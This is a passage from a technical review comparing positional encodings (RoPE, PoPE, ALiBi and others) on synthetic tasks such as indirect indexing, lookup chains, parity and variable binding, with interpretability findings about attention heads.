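Swapping the letters moves the head's attention to the wrong place. It follows the k instead of the position.

A trained head can avoid this by giving every letter's key the same angle in the pairs it uses for position. Then $\phi_k$ is constant and the preferred distance no longer depends on the letter. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with conventional RoPE can attend to the token a fixed number of steps back, as long as the numerical precision keeps that token's score far enough above the others. A head can also match by content, because RoPE's slow pairs barely turn on inputs this short.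 In a head with 64 entries, 12 of the 32 pairs turn by less than 10 degrees over the whole 47-token input. So the interference between content and position that the polar formula describes is possible in a RoPE model but not inevitable.

### How PoPE removes the shift

PoPE doesn't combine the entries of a query or key into pairs. Each entry becomes an arrow of its own, whose length comes from the content and whose angle comes from the position. For a head with $d$ entries, the score is

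$$\sum_{c=1}^{d}\operatorname{sp}(q_c)\,\operatorname{sp}(k_c)\cos\big((s-t)\theta_c+\delta_c\big),\qquad \operatorname{sp}(x)=\ln(1+e^{x}).$$

The softplus function sp turns any number into a positive one, which can serve as a length. For example, it turns −2 into 0.13 and 2 into 2.13. A constant $\delta_c$ replaces the content-dependent term $\phi_k-\phi_q$. The model learns one $\delta_c$ for each component and uses it for every token. In the example above, if both letters have keys of length 1, a $\delta$ of 90 degrees gives the token three places back a score of 1.00 and the token two places back a score of 0.87, whichever order the letters are in.

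Without the $\delta$ terms, every cosine is largest at distance zero, so a head could never score a token three places back above the current one based on position alone. For indirect indexing, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues initialized the $\delta$ terms to random angles around the full circle, so from the start of training, different components peaked at different distances.

PoPE also has twice as many rotation speeds as RoPE, because it uses one per entry instead of one per pair. A head with 64 entries has 64 speeds instead of 32. Switching from RoPE to PoPE therefore changes four things at once: it removes the content-dependent angle, adds $\delta$, makes all lengths positive with softplus and doubles the number of speeds. The extra computation is too small to matter here, at less than 1% for 47 tokens by the researchers' formula.

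### The six results

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy over three seeds. Chance level for the normalized accuracy is the accuracy of picking a random letter from the string, which averages 3.5% over strings of 20 to 40 letters.

| Encoding | Accuracy (%) | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.82 ± 2.91 | 0.95 |
| RoPE on half the channels | 28.50 ± 6.10 | 0.26 |
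| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.35 ± 10.77 | 0.25 |
| RoPE | 11.16 ± 2.45 | 0.08 |
| Learned | 10.08 ± 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Sinusoidal | 1.90 ± 0.04 | −0.02 |

"RoPE on half the channels" leaves half of each query and key unrotated, so a head can use that half to match by content alone. "ALiBi on half the heads" applies the distance penalty in four of the eight heads and leaves the other four without a positional signal.

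Every RoPE run scored below 15% and every PoPE run above 90%, so one lucky run doesn't explain the gap between them. These bounds follow from the means and standard deviations, because none of three numbers can lie more than about 1.42 standard deviations from their mean. The runs with ALiBi on half the heads may have differed a lot from one another, so their mean is less informative.

The models with sinusoidal encodings scored 1.90%, about what random guessing among the 52 letters would give (1/52 is 1.92%), so they apparently didn't even learn that the answer is always in the string. Learning that requires no positional information, since a head that attends equally to all tokens can register which letters are present. Training most likely stalled near the start, for reasons that have little to do with what sinusoidal encodings can represent. Sinusoidal encodings worked best for direct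 indexing in the length-generalization tests of Altabaa and colleagues.

### What a model can score without solving the task

A score of 11% is well above the 3.3% expected from picking a random letter of a 30-letter string. But a model could score around 11% in several ways without being able to count to an arbitrary offset.

The exact numbers depend on how the program handles offsets that run past the end of the string, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not specify. The table covers two possibilities for a 30-letter string. The program may redraw the letter and the offset until the target lies inside the string, or continue counting from the other end.

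| Strategy | Accuracy if redrawn (%) | Accuracy if wrapped around (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any of the 52 letters | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pick a random letter from the string | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Use the offset but ignore the named letter | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Solve offsets 0 and +1, otherwise pick a random letter from the string | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Narrow the target down to nine neighbouring letters | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Find the named letter but use only the direction of the offset | 12.8 | 9.7 |

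A model that ignores the named letter can still do better than a random guess, because a large offset rules out part of the string. If the target is 15 places to the left of the named letter in a string of 20 letters, it must be one of the first five.

In the last strategy, the model finds the named letter and checks whether the offset is negative, zero or positive. If the offset is zero, it repeats the named letter. Otherwise, without counting, it picks a random letter up to 15 places away on the correct side.

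It is also plausible that the RoPE and learned-encoding models solved only offsets 0 and +1, because these are probably the easiest questions in the dataset. Offset 0 requires copying the named letter, and offset +1 requires finding the letter after it, which is induction-style retrieval. A model that had learned just these two would score about as well as those models did. The three runs with learned encodings ended within a fraction of a point of each other, which hints that they all learned the same partial solution.

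Accuracy per offset would distinguish these possibilities. A model that solves two offsets scores 100% on those and about 3% on the rest. A model that narrows the target down to nine letters scores about 11% at every offset, and one that uses only the direction scores 100% at offset zero and 15% or less everywhere else. With 10,000 test examples, there are roughly 320 per offset, enough to detect these differences. Because no letter repeats, each wrong letter from the string also identifies the position the model chose. Plotting the distance between that position and the correct one would show whether the errors fall close to the target or far from it.

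The same breakdown would be useful for PoPE. Its remaining 5% of errors could be spread evenly across offsets or concentrated at the largest ones. If they are concentrated there, the model may have learned a separate rule for each common offset instead of a general way to count.

### Testing the entanglement explanation

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use the term entanglement for the way RoPE mixes content and position. They write that PoPE learns the task "presumably" because it can match the two separately. Although they describe the task in their abstract as requiring indexing "solely by position or by content", each question requires both, one after the other, so a low score doesn't show which lookup failed.

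Some of the evidence fits their explanation. Leaving half the channels unrotated, which lets the model match content there without rotation, raised accuracy from 11% to 28.5%. They suggest accuracy rose no further because the content-dependent angle is still present in the other half.

Jerad and colleagues also found that RoPE helps with some lookups and hurts others. They trained models to recognize simple patterns in strings, and measured the longest strings on which the models remained perfect. They tested seven values of RoPE's base, the constant (usually 10,000) that sets its rotation speeds. RoPE did better than no positional encoding at recognizing strings that end with a given letter for six of the seven values. It did worse for all seven at recognizing strings that start with a given letter, and strings that contain "ab" anywhere, which combines a search at any distance with a step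 to a neighbour. This suggests that RoPE's sensitivity to distance hurts when the relevant token could be anywhere, as the named letter can in indirect indexing.

Entanglement alone does not easily explain the results for the other encodings. ALiBi subtracts its distance penalty from the content score, so content cannot shift the penalty, yet the ALiBi models reached only 27%. The obvious explanation is that ALiBi has no easy way to select an exact distance. Learned encodings don't have that limitation. They can store a token's position in separate entries, and a head that finds the named letter can copy that position, as in the hand-constructed three-layer solution. With one or two more layers to combine the digits of the offset, that solution fits in eight layers. The models with learned encodings still scored only 10%, so this recipe can fail on the task even when a solution exists and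 no rotation interferes with it.

The angle that PoPE removes can be useful. In indirect indexing, the answer's distance from the last token depends on the position of the named letter and the offset. Once earlier layers have computed this distance, a RoPE model can encode it in the query's angle. For a pair that turns 30 degrees per place, turning the query by another 60 degrees moves the peak of its attention score by two places. PoPE can't do this because a query's content affects only the lengths of its components, so it has to strengthen some components and weaken others. For example, if two components both turn 30 degrees per place and peak at three and six places back, equal strengths give a combined peak at four and a half places, and changing the balance moves that peak.

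PoPE therefore outperforms RoPE on this task despite removing a convenient way to choose a distance. The harm may come mainly from the key's angle, which makes the preferred distance vary from letter to letter, while the query's angle is harmless or helpful. Alternatively, one of PoPE's other changes may explain the result. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed softplus and $\delta$ separately in a 124-million-parameter language model and found that each contributed to the improvement, but they did not repeat this test on indirect indexing.

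### Controls that would settle it

The experiment shows that RoPE did not learn indirect indexing under one training recipe, which doesn't establish that it can't. Slow or unlucky optimization would produce the same 11%, and a few runs, requiring fairly little compute, could distinguish that from an inability to learn the task.

The published settings for this task use a single peak learning rate, but different encodings may train best at different rates. The tuning is somewhat suspect because other results in the PoPE paper could be improved. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, worked from the PoPE code on music and genome data. They found a fault in how it loaded finite datasets, replaced the loader and retuned the training. PoPE then scored better than its published results on both music datasets. If RoPE's accuracy on indirect indexing rose sharply at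 another learning rate, its published 11% would mostly reflect the training settings.

Training stopped after 100,000 steps, and some RoPE runs might have solved the task at 200,000 or 500,000. Plots of accuracy during training would help judge how likely this is, by showing whether accuracy was still rising at the last step or had been flat for 80,000 steps. Longer runs would also need a longer learning rate schedule, because the updates were already small by the end of the original runs.

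The program can generate unlimited fresh strings, so a model could train on more data instead of seeing the same million examples six times. The first check is training-set accuracy. If a RoPE model scored far higher there than on the test set, it would be memorizing examples, and fresh data might well fix that. If it scored 11% on both, more data alone would probably do little.

RoPE's effect on learning may depend on the training data. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) compared RoPE with absolute encodings in small models that had to learn from examples in their context. Models with RoPE were markedly less accurate and had trouble forming heads that attend to the previous token, but sufficiently complex data made up for the disadvantage. According to the paper, relative encodings in general, which would include PoPE, make such heads less likely to form. If that is right,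 avoiding entanglement is not enough by itself to make step-by-step lookups easy to learn.

A RoPE head of twice the width would have 64 rotation speeds, as many as a PoPE head in this experiment. A PoPE variant in which neighbouring entries share a speed would have 32, as many as RoPE. The choice of speeds can matter by itself. *LeRoPE* (2026) improved language models by making RoPE's speeds learnable, and found that a single speed consistently came to dominate the positional part of the attention score.

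The most direct test of the entanglement explanation would start from PoPE and put the content-dependent angle back, first for keys only and then for queries only, with softplus, $\delta$ and the number of speeds unchanged. If accuracy collapsed with the key's angle but not with the query's, that would be strong evidence for a version of the explanation specific to keys. If accuracy stayed near 95% in both cases, the explanation would be wrong for this task.

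Even if RoPE did learn the task under a better training recipe, PoPE's result would still be of interest. An encoding that learns from a million examples what another learns from ten million has a real advantage, and the small training set was meant to test sample efficiency. But that advantage would not show that RoPE is unable to separate content from position.

### Replications and related tests

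As of December 2026, no independent replication of the indirect indexing result seems to have appeared. A replication should be easy to attempt, since the dataset takes a few lines of code and the model is modest in size. An independent implementation of the encoding, *PoPE-pytorch*, is also available on PyPI, but its documentation gives no results on the task.

Lévy and colleagues ran the nearest independent test, training four-layer models on 15 other synthetic tasks, with inputs of length 256 and three seeds. They were proposing a rival encoding, so they had a stake in the outcome, as did the researchers behind the original comparison. On average, RoPE was in the leading group, while PoPE and the models without positional encoding trailed. PoPE did best on tasks from formal language theory, such as reversing a string or checking whether it contains an even number of ones, but was weaker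 on tasks meant to test retrieval and position.

One of those tasks is to return the digit a given number of places from the end of a string, so 3141592 with an offset of 3 gives 5. The offset varies between examples, as in indirect indexing, but the model doesn't have to find a named letter first. If PoPE's main advantage is cleaner matching by position, it should do well on this task. The group's weak result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the entanglement explanation, though not strong evidence, because two of the three tasks in the positional group are forms of key–value recall and could be responsible for the result.

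## Experiments that separate position from content

RoPE did poorly on indirect indexing, but it beat all five alternatives on another task that combines content with position. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on two tasks made from random words. RoPE won on the distance task, in which each sequence contains two trigger words and the model must classify how far apart they are. The other task, counting, does not depend on position, because the model must count the words that belong to a fixed set of 20, wherever they appear.

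The models had six layers with 16 heads each and read sequences of up to 128 tokens. The table gives accuracies averaged over five seeds. MLA (multi-head latent attention) is a design from the DeepSeek language models, in which each head uses RoPE for one part of its query and key and no positional encoding for the rest.

| Model | Distance task (%) | Counting task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64 | 69.43 |
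| No positional encoding | 3.51 | 77.69 |
| MLA | 88.34 | 97.41 |

RoPE's disadvantage on the counting task is less certain than its advantage on the distance task. In the table, RoPE trails the model without positional encoding by eight points, but elsewhere in the paper Gu and colleagues write that it performs strongly on counting and nearly matches the models without a positional bias.

Among the six standard options, RoPE did best on the distance task and absolute encoding came second. ALiBi did poorly, and an encoding that adds a learned number for each distance to the attention score failed completely. Gu and colleagues argue that the task requires mixing content with position, which RoPE does and ALiBi does not.

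ALiBi's failure looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what it can express. An ALiBi head that finds the other trigger word by content gives it less weight the further away it is, so the weight indicates the distance. As with indirect indexing, the published settings list a single learning rate for all the encodings.

### One head does the positional work

Gu and colleagues next set each head's output to zero, one head at a time. In the RoPE model trained on the distance task, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. It also appeared in a model with eight layers, but not in a RoPE model trained on counting.

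The model without positional encoding also had no indispensable head, but that comparison means little. The model scored 3.5% on the distance task, so removing a head could hardly make it worse. MLA is a better comparison because it scored 88% and also had no indispensable head.

One RoPE head seems to be enough for this task. Accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used RoPE and the others had no positional encoding. Adding absolute position vectors to the input of a full RoPE model spread the work over several heads in the first layer, but in deeper layers it was again concentrated in a single head.

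The proposed cause is a small early advantage that grows during training. One head may happen to be slightly better than the others at detecting a certain distance. With RoPE, examples that share this distance push the head's weights in the same direction, as long as the learning signal is strong enough. The gradient, which determines how each weight changes, is computed from the last layer back to the first, and each layer multiplies the leading head's advantage. If each layer multiplied it by 1.5, five layers would multiply it by about 7.6. The leading head then learns the task first and leaves little error for the others to learn from.

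This argument requires the factor to exceed one at every layer, which the stated assumptions don't guarantee. By contrast, Gu and colleagues prove that the corresponding pushes can cancel out with ALiBi, but their proof uses a specially constructed batch of examples and gives little evidence about ordinary ones. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, may account for part of the pattern: once one head solves the task, there is no further benefit if the others learn it.

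The head doesn't seem to learn a general way to measure distance. In a harder version, the model had to add up the distances between several trigger words. RoPE models reached near-perfect training accuracy but failed on longer sequences.

### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define what it means for an attention head to work by position or by content on a particular input. The head acts positionally if the score it gives each earlier position stays the same when the tokens there trade places, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

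An attention head can be both positional and symbolic on the same input only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Suppose the letter a is at position 1 and the letter b is at position 2. Because the head is symbolic, a would keep its score if it were moved to position 2. Because the head is also positional, position 2 gets the same score whether it holds a or b. So a at position 1 and b at position 2 have the same score. This works for any two earlier tokens, so the head attends to all of them equally and can't pick one out.

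The theorem also covers heads that are only approximately positional or symbolic. Let $P$ be the average squared change in the score at a fixed position, over all rearrangements of the earlier tokens, and let $S$ be the average squared change in the score of a token as it moves. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{scores})\le P+S .$$

A head with strong preferences has a large variance on the left-hand side, so it must be sensitive to content, position or both. The theorem allows a head to mix the two. To find the most recent z in a string, for example, a head has to search by content and use position to pick the latest match.

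### Opening and closing RoPE's rotation speeds

RoPE rotates pairs of dimensions at different speeds. To test what each speed is good for, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single pair, whose speed they chose. Models with a slow pair failed at direct indexing with the number last, and models with a fast pair failed at key–value retrieval.

A slowly rotating pair gives neighbouring positions almost the same score, so it can't pick out one of them. A fast pair can, but it also changes the score of a matching key as the key moves, so a wrong key at a favourable distance may score higher. Indexing also limits how fast a pair can rotate, because a pair that completes a full turn within the string can give two different positions similar scores.

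When the speed was too low for indexing, accuracy was worst for positions in the middle of the string, probably because a token there has close competitors on both sides, while one at the end has them on only one side.

Another task was to retrieve the value that followed the last occurrence of a repeated key. A head with one pair of dimensions could not learn it, but a head with two pairs could if one pair didn't rotate and the other didn't rotate too fast. RoPE's mixture of rotation speeds can therefore let one head combine content with position.

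Because the researchers chose the speeds, these results are stronger causal evidence than observations of a finished model. They also examined Google's Gemma 2 language model while it answered questions about 256 names, each paired with a colour. The model's slow rotary pairs mostly behaved symbolically and its moderately fast ones positionally. Some of its fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe a similar trade-off in long texts, where fast pairs help a head distinguish positions but can disrupt its tendency to give one token more attention than another. Across 49 long-context test settings, they found that performance on retrieval tasks suffered mainly from the failure to distinguish positions.

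In the trained indexing model, all keys pointed in nearly the same direction, while queries pointed in a different direction for each requested position. So training can get around the entanglement invoked to explain indirect indexing in this way, at least when a single head has a purely positional task.

### Chains of numbers and chains of letters

Indirect indexing needs several lookups in a row, which one layer can't test. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, studied chains of lookups in two versions. These are short examples with two hops each:

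| Version | Input | Path | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | c f k p 3 1 2 | the last token, 2, leads two places back to 3, which leads three places back to f | f |
| Letter | a4 b3 c2 fb ec gf | the last token, gf, leads to the pair that starts with f, which leads to the pair that starts with b | b3 |

The researchers trained a separate 12-layer RoPE model, with one head per layer, on each version. Every input had 17 tokens and required one to four hops, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. The number model learned one hop first and then the longer chains in turn, while the letter model learned all four lengths at about the same time.

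Altabaa and colleagues trained their models on each number of hops separately, and those models failed most two-hop tasks. The number model's progress supports the idea that learning short chains can help a model learn longer ones, but the letter model's progress does not. The tasks also differ in other ways.

Urrutia and colleagues measured how positional and how symbolic each head was throughout training. At first, every head scored high on both measures, because an untrained head attends almost uniformly. One of each head's scores then fell, and by the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become "pure", meaning clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter model used only symbolic heads, while the number model used both kinds. Each version was run only once, so the results show that pure heads and high accuracy appeared together, but not that a model needs pure heads to succeed.

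In the number model, the first four layers relied mainly on pairs that turn 50 to 57 degrees per token, while the last seven relied on pairs that turn about 0.3 degrees. The early layers carry out the hops, and the later layers only preserve the answer. In the example above, the token 3 attends three places back in the first layer and copies the f. The last token attends to the 3 in the same layer but copies nothing, because the 3 is a number, not a letter. In the second layer, the 3's position holds an f, and the last token copies it.

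This method uses one layer per hop, so it needs more layers than the doubling method for long chains. Models reportedly sometimes learn shortcuts that combine more than one hop in a layer, which may make the models less robust on long inputs.

### Longer inputs

To test longer inputs, Urrutia and colleagues inserted extra tokens before the part of the string that held the answer, which left all the distances the model needed unchanged. The letter model still scored above 90% at 850 tokens, 50 times its training length, while the number model barely generalized.

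They attribute the difference to the gap between a head's highest and second-highest scores. When a head has one rotating pair that encodes positions as angles, a longer input puts more positions on the same circle, so some wrong position comes closer to the right angle. For an input of length $n$, the gap is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, a bound of 0.068 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100.

A head that looks for letters can instead space them evenly around the circle and use a pair that hardly rotates. If $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring letters and $\theta$ is the rotation per token, the gap at a distance of $n$ tokens is at most $1-\cos(\omega-n\theta)$. With eight letters and a value of $\theta$ typical of the trained letter model, this bound is 0.26 at 17 tokens and 0.13 at 100.

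The theory predicts the contrast correctly but not the lengths. The second formula reaches zero at about 290 tokens, where the trained letter model still worked well. One reason may be that the formulas describe a head with a single pair, while the trained heads had 64 pairs and could combine them.

The same study tested one-hop versions on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with written reasoning switched off. At 100 tokens, these models scored 6% to 8% on the number version and 66% to 86% on the letter version. The comparison somewhat favours letters, because the researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on a short letter task and set no such requirement for numbers.

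### Parity and random access

Two years earlier, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) had argued in *Your Context Is Not an Array* that Transformers trained on language find tokens by content and struggle with random access, which means fetching the token at an arbitrary position. They attributed such models' failure on long arithmetic problems to this difficulty.

The main test was running parity. The model reads a string of bits and writes, for each bit, whether the number of ones up to that bit is odd (1) or even (0). For 1 0 1 1, it should write 1 1 0 1. Each step is easy if the model has the previous parity and the next bit. The previous parity is the last thing it wrote, but it has to fetch the next bit from the right place in the input.

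Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models of 350 to 560 million parameters to compute parity, training on 10 to 20 bits and testing on up to 60. One model used ALiBi, one RoPE and one learned position encodings. In the standard format, the ALiBi model generalized hardly better than when it gave the final parity without intermediate steps. It generalized perfectly when each bit was placed directly before the running parity, so that the model didn't have to retrieve the bit from earlier in the sequence. The other two models gave similar results.

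Labels also solved the problem. The researchers put a random word before each bit and the same word before the matching parity, as in "cat 1 sun 0 map 1" followed by "cat 1 sun 1 map 0". The model could now find the next bit by matching its word, and it again generalized perfectly to 60 bits. A label before every third bit worked almost as well. Giving matching digits the same label similarly helped a model add longer numbers than those in its training data.

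Four variations on the parity labels failed:

- the same symbol before every bit
- different words in the input and the output
- a repeating cycle of ten colours
- consecutive numbers

The first two show that the benefit depends on the labels matching, not just on adding tokens or making each bit distinct. But matching labels didn't help a model trained from scratch, possibly because using them requires a step from the word to its neighbour, which the other models may have learned from language.

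The paper's title somewhat overstates what the parity experiment supports. On a 40-bit string without labels, the model attended to the right bits only up to the 20th, and the longest training strings had 20 bits. So it had learned to retrieve bits by position, but only within the range covered in training. The number labels probably failed for a similar reason, since the label 21 never appeared in training.

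### Why RoPE wins one task and fails another

| | Distance task | Number chains | Indirect indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | is the answer | in the input, one token per number | in the input, as a sign and digits |
| Counted from | a trigger word | the number itself | a named letter elsewhere in the string |
| Layers × heads | 6 × 16 | 12 × 1 | 8 × 8 |
| Vector length | 256 | 128 | 512 |
| Rivals to RoPE | absolute, ALiBi and others, but not PoPE | none | PoPE and four others |
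| Result for RoPE | 93% | learned up to four hops | 11% |

The most likely reason is where the counting starts. In the distance task, the query can come from the later trigger word itself, and RoPE makes its score with the earlier one depend directly on the distance between them. In the number chains, each offset starts from the number token itself. The model can give the token 3 a query angle that matches best three places back, and the trained number model's queries roughly followed this pattern. In indirect indexing, the offset starts from a letter elsewhere in the string, so the last token can't use RoPE's sensitivity to distance until earlier layers have located that letter.

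The form of the offset may matter too. In the distance task, the model never has to convert a number into a shift in position. In the number chains, it can learn one angle for each number token, but in indirect indexing it first has to combine a sign and up to two digits.

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because RoPE succeeded on the distance task with smaller models, which had roughly 3 million parameters compared with 25 million for indirect indexing. The amount of training was similar, at about 7 million examples for the distance task and 6.4 million for indirect indexing, counting repeats.

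The contrast arises partly because the studies compared RoPE with different methods. RoPE looks weak on indirect indexing mainly in comparison with PoPE, which Gu and colleagues did not test. It scored about the same as learned absolute positions. Keeping part of each head unrotated helped on indirect indexing, and MLA, which does something similar, was strong on both of Gu and colleagues' tasks. This fits the finding that slow or unrotated pairs are better for finding a token by content.

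PoPE might well lose to RoPE on the number chains, because a PoPE query can't change its angle to suit the number. A fairer comparison would train a model with each encoding on the same strings and three questions: how far apart z and N are, which letter is three places from the end, and which letter is three places left of z. If RoPE matched PoPE on the first two and failed only the third, the problem would be the starting point of the count. If RoPE also failed the second, the problem would be matching by position itself.

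## Variable binding: looking inside a model trained on symbolic programs

Variable binding, like indirect indexing, combines a search by content with a step to another position, but the step is always the same size. In programming, dereferencing means following assignments such as b=a and a=7 until they lead to a value, and each assignment counts as one hop.

Artificial programs often contain easier clues to the answer, so a model can get it right without following the chain. Researchers have looked inside trained models to find out which method they use.

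### Why binding seemed to need a special memory

In a conventional computer, a variable's name stands for a memory address, which holds the variable's current value. The same instruction can read the address whatever value it holds, and a program can overwrite that value at any time. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind also operates on structured symbols. One of their reasons was systematicity, meaning that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

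They described the neural networks of the time as having no memory except their connection weights. Weights change slowly, through training, so they are poorly suited to storing a value that differs from one sentence to the next. Activating the units for John, Mary and loving doesn't help either, because it doesn't specify who loves whom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a computer. But then the symbols would still explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists, who wanted to explain thought with networks. Their theory was inadequate if it could not explain systematicity, and it was not an alternative to the symbolic theory if it explained systematicity by implementing a symbolic system.

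Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many connectionists were already building structured representations. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gave a general recipe. Each name is a vector $n_i$, each value is a vector $v_i$, and the network stores the sum of their products:

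$$M=\sum_i v_i\,n_i^{\top},\qquad M\,n_a=\sum_i v_i\,(n_i\cdot n_a)=v_a .$$

The last step holds if the name vectors have length one and are at right angles. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the bindings a=7 and b=2 add up to (7, 2), and multiplying by the vector for a gives back 7. If the name vectors overlap, the values interfere. The running total in linear attention is a sum of the same form.

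Researchers proposed several such models, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it generally remained unclear whether they met the challenge.

### Pointer Value Retrieval and LEGO

In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) turned the question into a training task. The input is 11 digits, and the first points to one of the others. A pointer of 0 selects the second digit and a pointer of 3 selects the fifth, so the basic task is direct indexing with the pointer first. In harder versions, the model has to add up several digits starting from the selected one and give the last digit of the sum.

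In a version with images, two image-recognition networks fit their training data perfectly without learning the rule. Each input was a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit pointed to which of the other three was the answer. In training, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared in the top-right corner, and similar restrictions applied to the other two corners. The networks reached 100% on the training data but scored below chance on the combinations left out. They had learned that a pointer to the top-right corner never goes with an answer of 1, 2 or 3.

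Networks trained on digit sequences did better, answering correctly even when the selected digits formed a combination that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. This result excludes the runs in which training failed, so it doesn't show how often training succeeds.

A year later, a different group introduced LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, gave models shuffled assignments such as

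`a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e`

and asked for the value of every variable. The chain runs a, b, e, f, d, c, and the values are 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1.

One experiment compared two Transformers, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of 12 variables, with only the first six labelled in training. BERT has separate weights for each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. Both learned the six labelled variables. BERT did only slightly better than chance on the seventh and no better than chance on the rest, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth. Repeating a layer suits this task because each repetition can resolve one more variable.

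A BERT pretrained on ordinary text handled longer chains much better than one that started from random weights. The pretrained model already had heads that attend to other occurrences of the same token, and heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. To test whether these heads explained the advantage, the researchers trained a fresh BERT to produce the same two attention patterns, using random data rather than text. This recovered much of the advantage.

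The models that started from random weights also used a shortcut for the last variable in the chain, which they learned before almost all the others. This variable is easy to identify because it occurs only once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even. In the example, c occurs once and there are two minus signs, so c is +1. When the training labels included the last variable but not the middle ones, the models did worse on the middle ones.

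### Programs with distractors

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tried to close off such shortcuts. Each of their programs has 16 assignments followed by a query. Variables are lower-case letters, values are single digits, and every character is a token. This shortened program has six assignments:

```
a=1
b=a
d=2
e=d
c=b
f=e
#c:
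```

The query is c. The fifth line leads from c to b, the second from b to a, and the first from a to 1, so the answer is 1 after three hops. The assignments to d, e and f form a distractor chain. If the query were f, the answer would be 2, reached through e and d.

The first line always contains a digit, because there is no earlier variable for it to refer to. A simple rule is to answer with that digit. This gives 1 in both cases, which is right for c by luck and wrong for f.

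On later lines, the generator assigns a digit 30% of the time and an earlier variable 70% of the time. The probability that it extends a chain is proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. This produces long distractor chains, so a model can't succeed by taking the value at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues then balanced the dataset so that queries needing one, two, three and four hops were equally common.

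They trained a Transformer on 450,000 programs. It had 12 layers, eight heads per layer, RoPE and 37.8 million parameters. After 15 passes through the data, it answered more than 99.9% of 49,000 test programs correctly. In a separate run, they left 10% of the variable-digit combinations out of the training data, and the model did about equally well.

The binding model had almost the same vector length, heads per layer, batch size and number of training steps as the RoPE model that scored 11% on indirect indexing. So combining a content search with a positional step is not in itself too hard for RoPE at this scale. Indirect indexing is more likely hard because the size of the step varies, although the binding model also had four more layers and received feedback on every token instead of only on the answer.

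### Three phases of training

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | about 12% | guess a digit |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | jumps to 56% | answer with the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | rises from 56% to over 99.9% | follow the chain |

In the first phase, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. Its 12% accuracy was barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

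In the second phase, accuracy rose above 90% for programs with the answer on line 1 and to about 65% for those with the answer on line 2. These rules work well because the generator is more likely to extend long chains, a measure meant to prevent a different shortcut. A chain that starts early has more lines in which to grow, so the digit at the root of a long chain is often on one of the first lines. Accuracy on one-hop questions improved more slowly because their answer can be on any line.

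Accuracy began to climb again around step 14,000, after about two passes through the training data. Someone who had stopped training at step 10,000 could easily have concluded that the model can't learn variable binding. All six seeds went through the three phases with similar timing, so the plateau was not specific to one run.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose an explanation for such late, sudden improvement. Suppose a head gives the correct token a score $s$ and an attention weight $A$, and let $g$ be the effect on the loss of increasing that weight. Then the feedback that reaches the score is

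$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s}=A\Big(g-\sum_k A_k\,g_k\Big).$$

If the head puts 99.9% of its attention on other tokens, $A$ is at most 0.001 and the correct token's score barely changes. In a small Transformer trained on assignments and sums, attention first went to punctuation and keywords, and accuracy rose quickly once it moved to the variables. This fits the explanation, but it could also happen if the model learned variables late for some other reason. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the digit on line 1 may have drawn attention in the same way.

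### Following a value through the layers

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the trained model reaches its answers. This means replacing part of a model's internal state during a run and checking whether the answer changes. They patched the residual stream, the vector for each token that passes from layer to layer, with every layer adding its output to it.

One of their programs contains the assignments b=8, q=b and z=q, and asks for z. The procedure is as follows:

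1. Change the 8 to another digit, say 3, and run the model on this altered program. Save the vector of every token at every layer.
2. Run the model on the original program, but at one token and one layer, put in the saved vector.
3. Check whether the model now answers 3. If it does, that vector carried the value on which the answer depends.
4. Repeat for other tokens and layers.

Before the first layer, only the vector at the 8 can matter, because no other token has received its value yet. Across layers 6 to 9, the value moves to the b in q=b and then to the q in z=q. By about layer 10, it has reached the z in the query, and in layer 11 three heads pass it to the final colon, where the model answers.

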